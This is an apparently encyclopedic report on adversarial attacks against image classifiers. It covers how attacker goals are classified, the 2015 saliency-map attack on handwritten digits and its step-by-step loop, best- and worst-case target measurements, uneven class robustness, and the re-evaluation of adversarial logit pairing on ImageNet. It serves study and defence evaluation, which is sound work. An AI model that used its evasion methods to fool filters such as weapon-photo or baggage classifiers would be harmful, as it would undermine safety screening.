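# Targeted, untargeted and source/target misclassification: what attackers want from a classifier

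## What an attacker may want from a classifier

In adversarial machine learning, the study of learning systems that someone is trying to fool or disrupt, an attacker's goal specifies which wrong answers count as a success. A burglar at a face-recognition lock needs the system to output the name of a resident, while a fugitive walking past a camera needs only a name other than his own. The burglar's task can be much harder, even though both may use the same technique against the same model.

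A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. Serban, Poll and Visser (2018), in *Adversarial Examples*, write it as a function f that maps an input of n numbers to one of k labels. For a handwritten digit, the numbers are the brightnesses of the pixels and the labels are the digits 0 to 9. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, adjusts the function's parameters until its outputs agree as well as possible with the correct labels on a large set of examples. Many classifiers compute a probability for every class and output the class with the highest probability, which is the classifier's confidence.

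An adversarial example is an input designed to make a classifier err. In Serban and colleagues' formal definition, the attacker starts from an input that the classifier labels correctly and looks for the smallest change that produces a different label. Researchers measure the change by the number of altered pixels, the straight-line distance between the two images, or the largest change to any single pixel. They often set a perturbation budget, which is the largest change the attacker may make. Serban and colleagues doubt that security requires the changes to be small, because in most cases no human watches the inputs and the machine cannot distinguish a small change from a large one.

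Whether an attack deserves attention depends on who might carry it out, which security engineers describe in a threat model. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) defines a threat model as a profile of attackers that covers their motivation and capabilities. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a review of ten years of research, treats goal, knowledge and capability separately. A "white-box" attacker knows the trained parameters, while a "black-box" attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs. Attackers' capabilities differ mainly in access to the training data. In an evasion attack the attacker alters the input to a finished model, and in a poisoning attack the attacker alters the training data. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) called these attacks "exploratory" and "causative" respectively. The older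 names are still used, but not always with the same meaning. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (Chakraborty, Alam and colleagues, 2018), for example, reserves "exploratory" for attempts to find out how a model works.

### Four goals, and one that the list leaves out

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) listed four attacker goals in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, and many later papers adopt or shorten that list. It covers only attacks on deep neural networks that have already been trained. These networks are classifiers built from many layers of simple computing units.

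The mildest goal is confidence reduction, where the attacker wants the system to give its answer with less confidence, even if the answer stays right. Suppose a classifier correctly reads a 4 on a cheque with 99 per cent confidence, and an attack lowers that to 55 per cent. A bank that sends doubtful cheques to a clerk would now send this one. Serban and colleagues note that research on adversarial examples has not explored this goal.

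The next goal is plain misclassification, in which the attacker accepts any class other than the original. A 4 may become a 9, a 7 or a 1. This is also called nontargeted, random or error-generic misclassification; the rest of this report uses "untargeted".

In targeted misclassification, the attacker wants the classifier to output one chosen label, whatever the input. Papernot and colleagues give the example of an image that contains only speckles, which the network classifies as a digit. In source/target misclassification, the attacker also starts from a particular input, such as an existing image of a digit, and adds a few speckles so that the network classifies it as a different digit of the attacker's choice.

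Earlier experiments by other groups include both kinds of attack. Szegedy and colleagues altered a picture of a vehicle, imperceptibly to a human, until a network labelled it an ostrich, which is a source/target misclassification. Nguyen and colleagues made "fooling images", in which a person recognises nothing but which a network labels with high confidence, in one case as a television. That label is wrong, but no one can say which label would be right, so the image has no source class and Papernot and colleagues count it as purely targeted. *Evaluating Adversarial Evasion Attacks in the Context of Wireless Communications* (Flowers, Buehrer and Headley, 2019) mentions the same split, between attacks that start from a real input and attacks that start from noise. It leaves out attacks that start from noise because its attacker is a radio operator who hides a signal's type from an eavesdropper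 and still has to deliver a message.

The source class can be fixed or free, and so can the target class, which gives four combinations. The list names only three of them. (Confidence reduction falls outside this scheme because it doesn't require a wrong label.) The missing combination is a fixed source with a free target. A smuggler who wants a baggage scanner to overlook knives has this goal, because he doesn't care whether it labels a knife "umbrella" or "hairbrush". The natural name for this goal is source misclassification, since the attacker wants inputs from one chosen source class to receive any other label.

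That name is less settled than the others, and papers that study the goal tend to use different terms. In *CD-UAP*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) built a single perturbation that an attacker can add to any image. It makes a network misclassify images from a chosen group of classes and has limited influence on the rest. They call the attack "class discriminative" and the chosen classes "targeted classes", although these are the images' original classes. *Double Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) describes an attack that fixes both the original class, called the "targeted source class", and the class the network should assign instead, called the "sink class".

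### The set of winning outputs

For each source class s, let W(s) be the set of outputs that count as a win for the attacker. The goals differ in their choice of W(s). If W(s) is empty, the attacker gains nothing from inputs of class s. The last column of the table gives the number of winning pairs of source and output among the ten digits.

| Goal | Source | Target | W(s) | Winning pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
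| Untargeted | free | free | every label except s, for every s | 90 |
| Source misclassification | fixed: a | free | every label except a, if s = a; otherwise empty | 9 |
| Targeted | free | fixed: t | only t, for every s other than t; empty for t itself | 9 |
| Source/target | fixed: a | fixed: t | only t, if s = a; otherwise empty | 1 |

For k classes the counts are k(k − 1), k − 1, k − 1 and 1.

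A defence holds for W if, for every input of every class s, no change within the budget leads to an output in W(s). If V is a narrower goal, meaning that V(s) lies inside W(s) for every s, the defence also holds for V, because any output outside W(s) is also outside V(s). A defence that rules out untargeted misclassification therefore rules out everything else in the table, and one that protects 4s from any misreading protects them from being read as a 9. The converse is false, because a system that never reads a 4 as a 9 may still easily read it as a 7.

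The size of the change an attacker needs follows the same order. To reach W(s) from a given input, the attacker needs only the smallest of the changes that lead to the labels in W(s), so adding acceptable labels can reduce the required change but never increase it. An earlier survey, also titled *Adversarial Examples* (2017), describes a common untargeted attack that uses this fact. The attacker runs several targeted attacks and keeps the result with the smallest perturbation.

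Published numbers do not always follow the order. The argument is about attacks that exist, whereas an experiment counts the attacks that a search program found, and a search for any wrong label can get stuck where a search for a chosen label succeeds. The argument also assumes a defence that holds for every input. Most defences fail on some inputs, and researchers then report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach the stated goal. If an untargeted attack succeeds on 5 per cent of a test set with ten equally large classes, all the successes may fall in one class, and an attacker with that source class would then succeed half the time. The argument does not cover fooling images. They need an extra entry in the table, with t as the winning output for an input of no class, and a test on altered pictures of real digits does not measure this case.

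*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) defines a risk for one source class and one target class, another for a fixed target averaged over all sources, and a global risk averaged over all pairs, with equal weight for each class so that common classes do not dominate. The global risk is different from the risk of an untargeted attack. Suppose that within the budget every digit can reach exactly one of the nine wrong labels. An untargeted attacker then always succeeds, while the average over pairs is one in nine, about 11 per cent.

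W(s) does not record how many wins the attacker needs. With a free source, a single picture of the attacker's own making may be enough, as with the speckles, or every input may have to give the chosen label, which is much harder. W(s) also does not record whether the attacker wants to leave the remaining inputs undisturbed. An empty W(s) means that the attacker is indifferent to class s, whereas the attacks in *CD-UAP* and *Double Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations* are also meant to leave the classifier's behavior on other classes unchanged, for the sake of stealth. *Double Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations* describes sending more of the source class to the sink and keeping the other classes out of it as contradictory aims that the attacker has to trade off.

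Confidence reduction fits the notation if "output" means the whole list of probabilities instead of the winning label. W(s) then contains every list in which class s has a probability of at most some threshold c. If c is at least one half, every untargeted win is also a win here, because a wrong label can come out on top only when the right one has a probability of one half or less. Confidence reduction is then the widest goal, which fits the remark by Flowers and colleagues that it is the easiest. With a lower threshold, some misclassifications no longer count as wins. For example, if the classifier gives an image of a 4 a probability of 0.6 for "9" and 0.4 for "4", it has misclassified the image, but the attacker has not won at c = 0.2. Another variant, which *Security Matters* (2018) credits to Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan, applies to ranked answers. The attacker wins only by pushing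 the correct label out of the top k places, which is stricter than requiring an ordinary misclassification.

### Two classes: only the direction remains

Many security systems sort inputs into just two classes, malicious and harmless. Each input then has only one wrong label, so choosing the source class also determines the target class. The 2017 survey *Adversarial Examples* calls targeted and untargeted attacks equivalent in this case. That is correct for any single input, but across all the inputs a system receives, the attacker can still choose which errors to cause: malicious inputs that pass as harmless (false negatives), harmless inputs blocked as malicious (false positives), or both. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) cites malware detection, where defenders may care only about malicious programs that pass as benign.

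In 2010, Barreno and colleagues started from the direction of error an attacker wants. A virus author wants false negatives, so that the virus gets through and takes control of the machine. An unscrupulous merchant may prefer false positives, so that a filter blocks sales traffic to a competitor's web shop. Barreno and colleagues call the first an integrity attack and the second an availability attack. They analysed only two classes and left larger numbers to future work, saying that errors do not generalise straightforwardly to more classes.

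"False positive" has no obvious meaning for a digit reader, so integrity and availability violations need definitions that do not depend on the direction of the error. An integrity violation is a wrong output that serves the attacker while the system otherwise works normally. An availability violation makes the system useless or unreliable for its legitimate users. These definitions are close to the 2006 account by Barreno and colleagues, in which an availability attack causes so many false positives and false negatives that the system becomes effectively unusable. The set W(s) does not determine which violation an attacker wants. It may be the same for an attacker who gets a few amounts misread on his own cheques, which violates integrity, and one who causes misreadings on so many cheques that the bank switches the reader off, which violates availability.

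### The two meanings of "targeted"

Biggio and Roli describe the attacker's goal in three parts. The security violation is the damage to integrity, availability or privacy, where a privacy violation means extracting private information about the system, its users or its data. Attack specificity describes which samples the attack targets, from a specific set, such as those of one user or one protected service, to any sample. Error specificity describes which wrong output the attacker wants. The error is specific if the attacker needs one particular wrong class and generic if any wrong class will do.

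The idea of attack specificity goes back to the 2006 paper by Barreno and colleagues, whose running example is a network intrusion detector. Specificity runs on a continuous scale from targeted attacks, where the attacker has to get one particular exploit past the detector, to indiscriminate ones, where any exploit will do. The 2010 paper applies the distinction to spam. A spammer with one finished message needs the filter to miss that message, while a spammer with many variants needs it to miss only one of them. Combined with the choices between causative and exploratory and between integrity and availability, this gave at least eight kinds of attack. The 2010 paper also assigns a cost to every label an instance might receive. Unlike W(s), these costs can represent some wins as worth more than others, and a targeted attack is one where the high costs are concentrated on a few instances.

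When there are only two classes, a sample has just one possible wrong label, so earlier work didn't need a term for it. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017) introduced error specificity because "misclassify" can mean more than one thing in a problem with many classes.

By then the word "targeted" had two meanings. Barreno and colleagues used it to describe the victims, and Papernot and colleagues used it to describe the output. The two properties are independent. A man who wants one particular letter to be misdelivered, through any misreading of its postcode, is targeted in the older sense but untargeted in the newer one. A vandal who wants the sorting machine to read every digit on every envelope as 0 is targeted only in the newer sense. Biggio and Roli kept the older sense and explained in a footnote that the newer one invites confusion,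 but *Security Matters* reported in 2018 that a targeted attack now commonly meant one with a particular output class. From here on, "targeted" refers only to the label that the attacker wants as output, and an attacker who cares about whom the error affects is described as having chosen victims.

Papers that use the newer sense still differ on whether the input can come from any class. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Physiological Computing* (2021) gives an example with classes A, B and C, in which a targeted attack forces the input into A whatever its true class. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, by contrast, treats "source-target" and "targeted" as two names for one goal. Many papers do the same, so a "targeted success rate" is often a rate for source/target misclassification. The older sense is also still in use. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation*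 (2026) studies models that keep adapting to incoming data. It contrasts "class-wise" targeted attacks, which might cause all stop signs to be classified as go signs, with its own "sample-wise" attack, which sends a selected subset of inputs to one label and tries to leave all other predictions unchanged. Both attacks aim for a chosen label but differ in how they select the inputs to misclassify.

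Authors also disagree about how many goals to list. *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for attacks on data in tables, keeps all four goals from 2015 but tests only the untargeted one, because it takes little compute and any error can disrupt a real system. Its example is a credit-scoring model that misclassifies a low-risk borrower as medium or high risk. However, a loan applicant who manipulates his own data gains only from a better rating, and an untargeted success rate also includes worse ratings.

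Other works from the same year list only two goals, targeted and untargeted, and leave out the source class. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of computer vision, adds that an untargeted attack primarily aims to degrade overall performance. This mixes error specificity with availability, and the fugitive in front of the camera has no interest in the system's overall performance. *Adversarial Attacks in Multimodal Systems* (2025) stretches "targeted" to cover the extraction of one person's training data, a privacy violation that involves no wrong label. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) gives formulas for both goals, but the formulas differ in more than the goal. In the targeted attack, the attacker minimises the size of the change, subject to the chosen class beating all others by a set margin. In the untargeted attack, the attacker maximises the classifier's error within a fixed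 limit on the size of the change. The first formula gives the size of change needed, while the second gives the error achievable with a change of limited size. Measuring how much harder it is to force a chosen class would require running both goals under the same formula.

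## Handwritten digits: every source and target pair measured

Ten digits form only 90 source/target pairs, so an experimenter can attack them all. Papernot and colleagues did this in the 2015 paper that listed the four goals. Theirs was probably the first full measurement of source/target misclassification. Their white-box attacker needs none of the training data.

The network is a version of LeNet, an early design for reading handwritten digits. Its inputs come from MNIST, a standard collection of digit images. Each image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, with brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Two rounds of filtering pick out local patterns and shrink the image, a layer of 500 units combines the results, and a last layer gives a probability for each digit. The trained network labelled 99.41 per cent of the test images correctly.

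### Two pixels at a time

The attacker needs to know how much each output would change if a given pixel became slightly brighter. This is a derivative, and Papernot and colleagues explain its use with a toy two-input network. They trained it to output 1 if both inputs round to 1, and 0 otherwise. For inputs of 1 and 0.37 it gives 0.11, which rounds to the correct answer, 0. For 1 and 0.43 it gives 0.95, which is wrong, because 0.43 also rounds to 0. The derivative has a sharp peak in this region, so the attacker can use it to find where a small nudge will change the answer.

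The digit network has 784 inputs and ten outputs, so it has 7,840 derivatives, one for each pair of input and output. Papernot and colleagues call the table of these derivatives the forward derivative (the standard name is the Jacobian matrix) and compute it layer by layer, from the pixels to the outputs. They stop just before the step that turns the outputs into probabilities, because that step makes the derivatives extreme.

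A saliency map then gives every pixel a score for the chosen target. Let a be the derivative of the target's output with respect to the pixel, and b the sum of the derivatives of the other nine outputs. If a is positive and b is negative, brightening the pixel raises the target's output and lowers the sum of the others, and the score is a × |b|. Otherwise the score is zero.

Very few single pixels meet both conditions, so the attack adds the derivatives of two pixels and scores the pair. In an example from the paper, one pixel has a = 5 and b = 0.1, and fails because it also raises the other classes. Another has a = −0.5 and b = −6, and fails because it lowers the target. Together they have a = 4.5 and b = −5.9, which gives a score of about 26.6.

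The full attack is a loop:

1. Compute the forward derivative for the current image.
2. Find the pair of unused pixels with the highest score.
3. Set both pixels to full brightness and remove them from the search.
4. Run the network on the new image. Stop if it outputs the target class, if the number of changed pixels has reached the limit, or if no pixels remain.

The loop never undoes a change, so a poor early choice stays in the image and counts towards the total.

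### Which digits are hard to leave and which are hard to imitate

Papernot and colleagues first tested the attack on one image of each digit, with no limit on the number of pixels it could change. It succeeded for all 90 source and target pairs. The easiest pair required changing 2 pixels (0.26 per cent of the image), and the hardest required changing 108 (13.78 per cent). A version that darkens pixels instead of brightening them also succeeded for every pair.

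They then attacked 10,000 images from the test set, aiming each one at each of the nine wrong labels in turn and changing at most 14.5 per cent of the pixels. Of these 90,000 attempts, 97.05 per cent succeeded, and the successful ones changed 4.03 per cent of the pixels on average, or about 32 pixels. Two more sets of 10,000 images, from the training and validation data, brought the overall success rate to 97.10 per cent. Each altered image took less than a second to make. Darkening pixels succeeded in only 64.7 per cent of 9,000 attempts.

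Broken down by pair, the success rates were uneven:

| Role of the digit | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Source (the attack has to leave it) | 1, 7, 9 | 0, 2, 8 |
| Target (the attack has to imitate it) | 0, 8, 9 | 1, 7 |

It is easy to make the classifier read a 1 or a 7 as another digit, but hard to make it read another digit as a 1 or a 7. The reverse is true of 0 and 8. A likely reason is that this version of the attack can only add bright pixels. Extra strokes easily turn a 1 into another digit, but they cannot erase the loop of a 0. By these averages, a fraudster would find it much easier to get a 1 on a cheque read as a 9 than to get an 8 read as a 1.

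To find out why some pairs were hard, Papernot and colleagues tracked the class probabilities during the attack. They measured how much change it took for the source class to stop being the most probable, and how much more it took for the target to become the most probable. Hard pairs needed more change in the first stage, while the second stage was similar for all pairs. The paper connects this with the network's confidence, which is higher for some source classes than for others.

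Confidence in the source class cannot fully explain how much an image must change, because that confidence is the same whichever target the attacker chooses, but images aimed at 1 needed the most change. The target also affects the first part of the attack, because the loop accepts only pixels that raise the target's score. If few such pixels are available, the image leaves its source class slowly.

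### Hardness, adversarial distance and human readers

A pair can be hard because the attack often fails or because it succeeds only with large changes. Papernot and colleagues combined the two in a measure called hardness. They ran the attack with nine limits on the share of pixels changed, from 0.3 to 38.3 per cent, and recorded the success rate τ and the average change ε for each pair at each limit. The hardness H(s,t) of target t from source s is the area under the curve of ε against τ, or ∫ ε dτ.

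Suppose that for one pair a tight limit gives 20 per cent success with an average change of 2 per cent of the pixels, and a loose limit gives 100 per cent success with an average change of 4 per cent. The pair's hardness is the area, 0.8 × 3 = 2.4. If another pair goes from 20 per cent success at a change of 3 per cent to only 60 per cent at a change of 5 per cent, its hardness is 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, which is lower even though the pair is plainly harder to attack. Hardness is therefore a fair comparison only between pairs whose success rates cover about the same range. This limitation probably made little difference to the digits, because 97 per cent of attempts succeeded at a limit of 14.5 per cent.

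Measuring hardness also requires thousands of attacks, so Papernot and colleagues defined the adversarial distance to predict it from the first saliency map alone. The distance equals 1 minus the share of pixels with a positive score, though the experiment counted pairs of pixels. If a tenth of the pixels could help the attacker, the distance is 0.9, and a value close to 1 predicts a hard target. Averaged over 1,000 images, the distances formed a pattern similar to that of the hardness values, but the evidence is a visual comparison of two shaded grids, without a correlation coefficient. The paper also proposes the smallest adversarial distance over all images and targets as a score for the whole network. This score suits an attacker who can choose both the image and the target.

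All of this assumes that people still see the original digit. Papernot and colleagues tested the assumption with 349 participants on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Participants correctly read 95.3 per cent of unaltered digits, about 90 per cent when the attack had changed up to 14.29 per cent of the pixels, and 71 per cent when it had changed more. The paper concludes that humans cannot perceive the changes, but participants answered only whether the image showed a digit and which one. Their answers show that the digits remained legible, but someone could read a digit correctly and still notice the altered pixels.

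### Best, average and worst targets

A grid of 90 numbers is hard to compare between networks. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) reduced it to three numbers. For the average case, they pick the target at random from the wrong labels. For the other two, they attack every wrong label. The best case, from the attacker's point of view, is the label that needed the least change, and the worst case is the one that needed the most. The best case corresponds to the untargeted goal.

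Suppose an image needs changes of size 0.8, 1.5 and 2.6 to be misclassified as A, B and C, the three wrong classes. An untargeted attack needs a change of only 0.8. A random target needs (0.8 + 1.5 + 2.6) / 3 = 1.63 on average, and the hardest target needs 2.6. If changes are limited to size 1, the untargeted attack always succeeds on this image, an attack on a random target succeeds one time in three, and an attack on the hardest target always fails. The same classifier can therefore look defenceless or secure, depending on which of these results is reported.

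Over many images, the best and worst cases may not describe any single target. Suppose a second image needs 2.6, 1.5 and 0.8 to reach A, B and C. The best case still averages 0.8 and the worst case 2.6, but an attacker who always wants A, or always wants C, needs 1.7 on average, and one who always wants B needs 1.5. The three targets are about equally hard, although the worst-case average is more than three times the best-case average.

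Carlini and Wagner built three attacks, one for each common measure of change, and ran them on the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and of CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes. Every attack succeeded for every target tested. The table gives the average change needed, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Data | Measure of change | Best case | Average case | Worst case |
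|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | number of pixels | 8.5 | 16 | 33 |
| MNIST | straight-line distance | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 |
| MNIST | largest change to a pixel | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10 | number of pixels | 5.9 | 13 | 24 |
| CIFAR-10 | straight-line distance | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| CIFAR-10 | largest change to a pixel | 0.0092 | 0.013 | 0.019 |

On MNIST, the hardest target requires about twice as much change to the image as the easiest by two of the measures, and about four times as many changed pixels. The ratios for CIFAR-10 are somewhat inflated because that network was only 80 per cent accurate, and an image it already misclassifies needs no change in the best case.

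The size of the gap also depends on the attack. Carlini and Wagner ran the 2015 attack on the same MNIST network, and it needed to change 20 pixels in the best case, 56 on average and 180 in the worst case, nine times as many as in the best case. Much of the apparent difficulty of the hard targets therefore came from the search rather than the network. The gap was even wider for the fast gradient sign method, a quick attack that shifts all pixels by the same amount. It succeeded on every MNIST image in the best case, 42 per cent in the average case and none in the worst case.

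The ranking of the pairs also differs between experiments. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, the hardest pair appears to be a 7 that must be classified as a 6, judging by one image of each digit. In the 2015 experiment, 7 was one of the easiest digits to turn into another, and 6 was not among the hard targets.

Attacks that start from a blank image showed the same change. The 2015 attack turned an all-black image into one image for each label, and a person could recognise the digits 0, 2, 3 and 5. None of the digits was recognisable with the stronger attacks. Carlini and Wagner's network already labelled the all-black image as a 1, so an attacker who only wants that output can submit the image unchanged, although 1 had been one of the hardest targets for attacks on real digits.

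These were small, undefended networks from 2015 and 2016, but the defences of the time did little to stop the attacks. Carlini and Wagner also attacked networks with defensive distillation, in which a second network learns from the first one's output probabilities. They again reached every target, changing 10, 19 and 36 pixels on MNIST instead of 8.5, 16 and 33. Papernot and colleagues added 18,000 altered images to the training data, which lowered their attack's success rate by 7.2 per cent and raised the average change by 37.5 per cent.

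### Uneven protection in models trained to resist attack

Training on altered images, known as adversarial training, has since become the standard defence. Researchers usually measure its effect by robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still labels correctly under attack. Robust accuracy on a single class measures resistance to source misclassification.

Some classes remain much easier to attack than others after adversarial training. In *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested a CIFAR-10 model trained with TRADES, a common form of adversarial training. They used AutoAttack, a standard set of four strong attacks, and allowed each pixel to change by up to 8/255 of the brightness range. Average robust accuracy was 52.51 per cent, but the weakest class had only 23.20 per cent. An attacker who starts from that class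 gets a wrong label for about 77 per cent of the images, including those the model misclassifies without an attack, compared with about 47 per cent on average.

More training data raises both average and worst-class robust accuracy, but a gap remains. A larger model trained on a million additional synthetic images reached 63.34 per cent on average and 35.10 per cent on its weakest class. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset with more classes, a model that averaged 31.30 per cent had zero robust accuracy on at least one class.

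Several groups have tried to fix this by giving more weight during training to the classes that do badly. Jin and colleagues found that the weakest class on the training images may not be the weakest on new images, which limits how much this weighting can help. Their method penalises a property of the robust confusion matrix, a table of the labels that attacked images of each class receive. Two more passes through the data with this method raised the TRADES model's accuracy on its weakest class from 23.20 to 36.30 per cent and its average accuracy slightly, to 53.46 per cent, which left a gap of 17 percentage points between the two.

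Different models often have the same weak classes. Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026), in *GF-Score*, compared 17 attack-resistant CIFAR-10 models and found that "cat" was the weakest class in 13 and "dog" in the other four. "Automobile" was the strongest in ten. Their scores use the model's confidence to estimate how large a change each class is guaranteed to withstand, not how often attacks succeed. The true limit may be higher. Still, the pattern agrees with other evidence. In *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026), an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 model that is not under attack correctly classifies 91.4 per cent of automobiles and 62.5 per cent of cats. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) found that a network's internal features for cats are close to those for dogs, birds and deer and far from those for automobiles and trucks. The weak classes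 in adversarially trained models seem to reflect a difficulty already present in the images.

Shah and colleagues also report that more robust models have larger gaps between classes, and they see a conflict between robustness and fairness. This finding depends on how one measures the gap. They subtract the lowest class score from the highest, which gives a difference that tends to grow when all the scores grow. Their paper also gives a relative measure, a version of the Gini coefficient that economists use for income inequality. By that measure, the five models with the highest overall scores are also the five with the most equal class scores.

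The order of weak classes isn't fixed outside CIFAR-10 either. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection* (2026) studies systems that compare aerial images of the same place and label what has changed. The vulnerable classes differed between datasets and between models. According to the paper, a low attack success rate for a single class means little if the class is rare or if the model hardly ever recognises it even without an attack.

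Scores for single classes don't show which class an attacked image is mistaken for. *Confusion-Geometry Rebalancing for Long-Tailed Adversarial Training* (2026) argues that an attacked image always crosses into a particular other class, and it uses this direction in training. For each source class, it selects a few targets that need a wider safety margin. It chooses them by combining how often attacked images move from the source to the target, how common the classes are in the training data, and how close they lie in the network's features.

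A robust confusion matrix can understate the risk of source/target misclassification, however, because it records only one wrong label per image, usually the one that an untargeted attack happened to reach. If attacked cats are nearly always classified as dogs, the entry for "truck" will be close to zero, even if an attack aimed at "truck" would succeed. *Optimized Instance Alteration for Explaining and Assessing Robustness of Classifiers* (2026) avoids this by searching for each target separately and recording the share of inputs from which that target is reachable within the budget. In its four-class toy demonstration, class 1 is reachable from 74 per cent of the points in class 0, class 2 from 14 per cent and class 3 from none. This approach resembles the digit experiment of 2015.

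Success rates still differ widely by target. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) attacked five ordinary networks for CIFAR-100, a collection with 100 classes, using perturbations designed on a different model. The success rate was 85.0 to 95.6 per cent with "bicycle" as the target and 14.6 to 26.5 per cent with "road". The paper suggests that networks recognise some classes by features, such as colour, that a perturbation cannot easily imitate. But a low rate for one attack does not mean that a target is unattainable. Although *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* also found that some targets need much larger changes than others, it tested all pairs of source and target and found none unattainable in practice.

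Attacking every pair takes much more computation as the number of classes grows. *Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models* (2025) instead picks two targets for each image by meaning, the wrong labels most and least similar to the right one. Aiming at the least similar label could push the model's answers further from the truth by about a third of the full range of the paper's scale. This figure includes attempts that missed their target.

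## ImageNet: how the chosen goal changes a robustness result

ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs for testing image classifiers, has 1,000 classes, which form 999,000 pairs of source and target, compared with 90 for the ten digits. Attacking every pair is rarely practical, so researchers have to choose which wrong labels to test. The choice matters more than with digits because many ImageNet classes are similar in both appearance and meaning.

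### When the wrong label is almost right

In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021) counted 130 canine classes, most of them dog breeds, and 59 bird classes among ImageNet's 1,000. An untargeted attack on a picture of a dog succeeds if the network names a different breed. Many people would make the same mistake, and it would usually do no harm. A high untargeted success rate on ImageNet may therefore come largely from trivial errors.

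Whether a mistake between similar classes is trivial depends on what the attacker wants. Suppose an online marketplace uses a classifier to block photographs of guns. A seller gains nothing if the classifier labels his revolver "rifle", because the marketplace blocks rifles too. Any label that isn't a weapon will do. But a trader in protected parrots may only need the classifier to label them as a common bird.

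The gun seller's W(s), the set of outputs that count as a win, contains every label except the weapons. His goal is narrower than untargeted misclassification and much wider than a single chosen label. Ozbulak and colleagues want experimenters to use ImageNet's class hierarchy to account for groups like the weapons when they count untargeted successes.

### A defence tested only against chosen labels

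In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) reported their defence's accuracy on ImageNet only under targeted attacks. They followed Athalye and colleagues, who had argued that accuracy under targeted attacks is more meaningful because an untargeted attack may merely swap two similar breeds of dog. A randomly chosen target is rarely so close to the true class. Even when the image shows a dog, only 129 of the 999 wrong labels are other canines.

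The defence builds on adversarial training. A network computes a raw score for every class, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. Adversarial training trains the network to label an altered picture of a collie "collie", but the logits may still differ widely from those of the original picture. Adversarial logit pairing adds a penalty for this difference, so training minimises J + λD, where J is the adversarial training loss, D is the average squared distance between the logits of each image and its altered copy, and λ is the weight of the penalty.

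Kannan and colleagues tested the resulting network with several attacks, including projected gradient descent. At each step of this attack, the attacker computes which way to shift every pixel to make the target class more probable, shifts all the pixels slightly, and trims any change that exceeds the budget. The budget was 16/255 of the brightness range for each pixel, and the attacks ran for at most ten steps. The target was either a random class or the one to which the network gave the lowest probability. Under the strongest of these attacks, the network labelled 27.9 per cent of the images correctly, compared with 3.9 per cent for adversarial training without pairing and 1.5 per cent for the best earlier defence.

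A targeted attack can end with the correct label, the attacker's label or some other wrong label. The 27.9 per cent is the share of images that received the correct label, so the other 72.1 per cent includes images that missed the target and were labelled as, say, a neighbouring breed. Measuring accuracy under a targeted attack therefore doesn't fully exclude the trivial errors. The attack success rate excludes them better, because it counts only the images that received the attacker's label.

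### The same defence under a longer attack

Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, used the same budget and random targets to test a network that Kannan and colleagues had released. The released test code ran the attack for 20 steps by default, and raising this to 100 lowered the accuracy significantly. Engstrom and colleagues then wrote their own version of projected gradient descent and ran it for up to 1,000 steps.

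| Test at 16/255 | Attack steps | Correct label | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kannan and colleagues, targeted | up to 10 | 27.9% | – |
| Engstrom and colleagues, targeted | up to 1,000 | 0.6% | 98.6% |
| Engstrom and colleagues, untargeted | up to 1,000 | 0.1% | 99.9% |

The targeted attack on its own refutes the claim for this network. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a 2019 guide to testing defences, requires anyone who claims to have broken a defence to stay within the threat model stated by the defence's designers. Engstrom and colleagues did so, since their attacker had the same goal, budget and access to the network. They changed only the number of steps, which the guide rejects as a limit on attackers because almost anyone who can compute 100 steps can also compute 1,000. The untargeted result lay outside the original claim, and Engstrom and colleagues included it only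 for completeness.

Plots of the loss, the quantity the attack minimizes, suggest why ten steps were too few. Pairing had made the loss bumpier around some images, which slowed the search. Misclassified images still existed within the budget, and a longer search found them.

Even if the 27.9 per cent figure had been correct, it would have shown only how well the defence resisted attacks with randomly chosen targets. Suppose that, within the budget, an attacker can move every image into any of its nine nearest classes but no others. A random target is one of those nine less than 1 per cent of the time, so a targeted attack almost always fails, while an untargeted attack always succeeds. Engstrom and colleagues point out that although a targeted attack is the stronger kind of attack, a defence that stops only targeted attacks is the weaker kind of defence. Athalye worked on both the earlier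 recommendation and the re-evaluation, which says that the recommendation applies to testing attacks and not to showing that a defence is secure.

The re-evaluation also criticizes Kannan and colleagues for using targeted attacks during training, because the network then trains on changes that lead to one selected class instead of on the most damaging changes allowed. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) later confirmed in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* that training with untargeted attacks makes a network more robust.

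Neither re-evaluation shows that logit pairing is worthless. Kannan and colleagues accepted Engstrom and colleagues' result but replied that their own published figures came from other models, which they had not released. According to Mosbach and colleagues, the network in the first re-evaluation was trained on clean examples, although Kannan and colleagues mainly recommended combining logit pairing with adversarial training.

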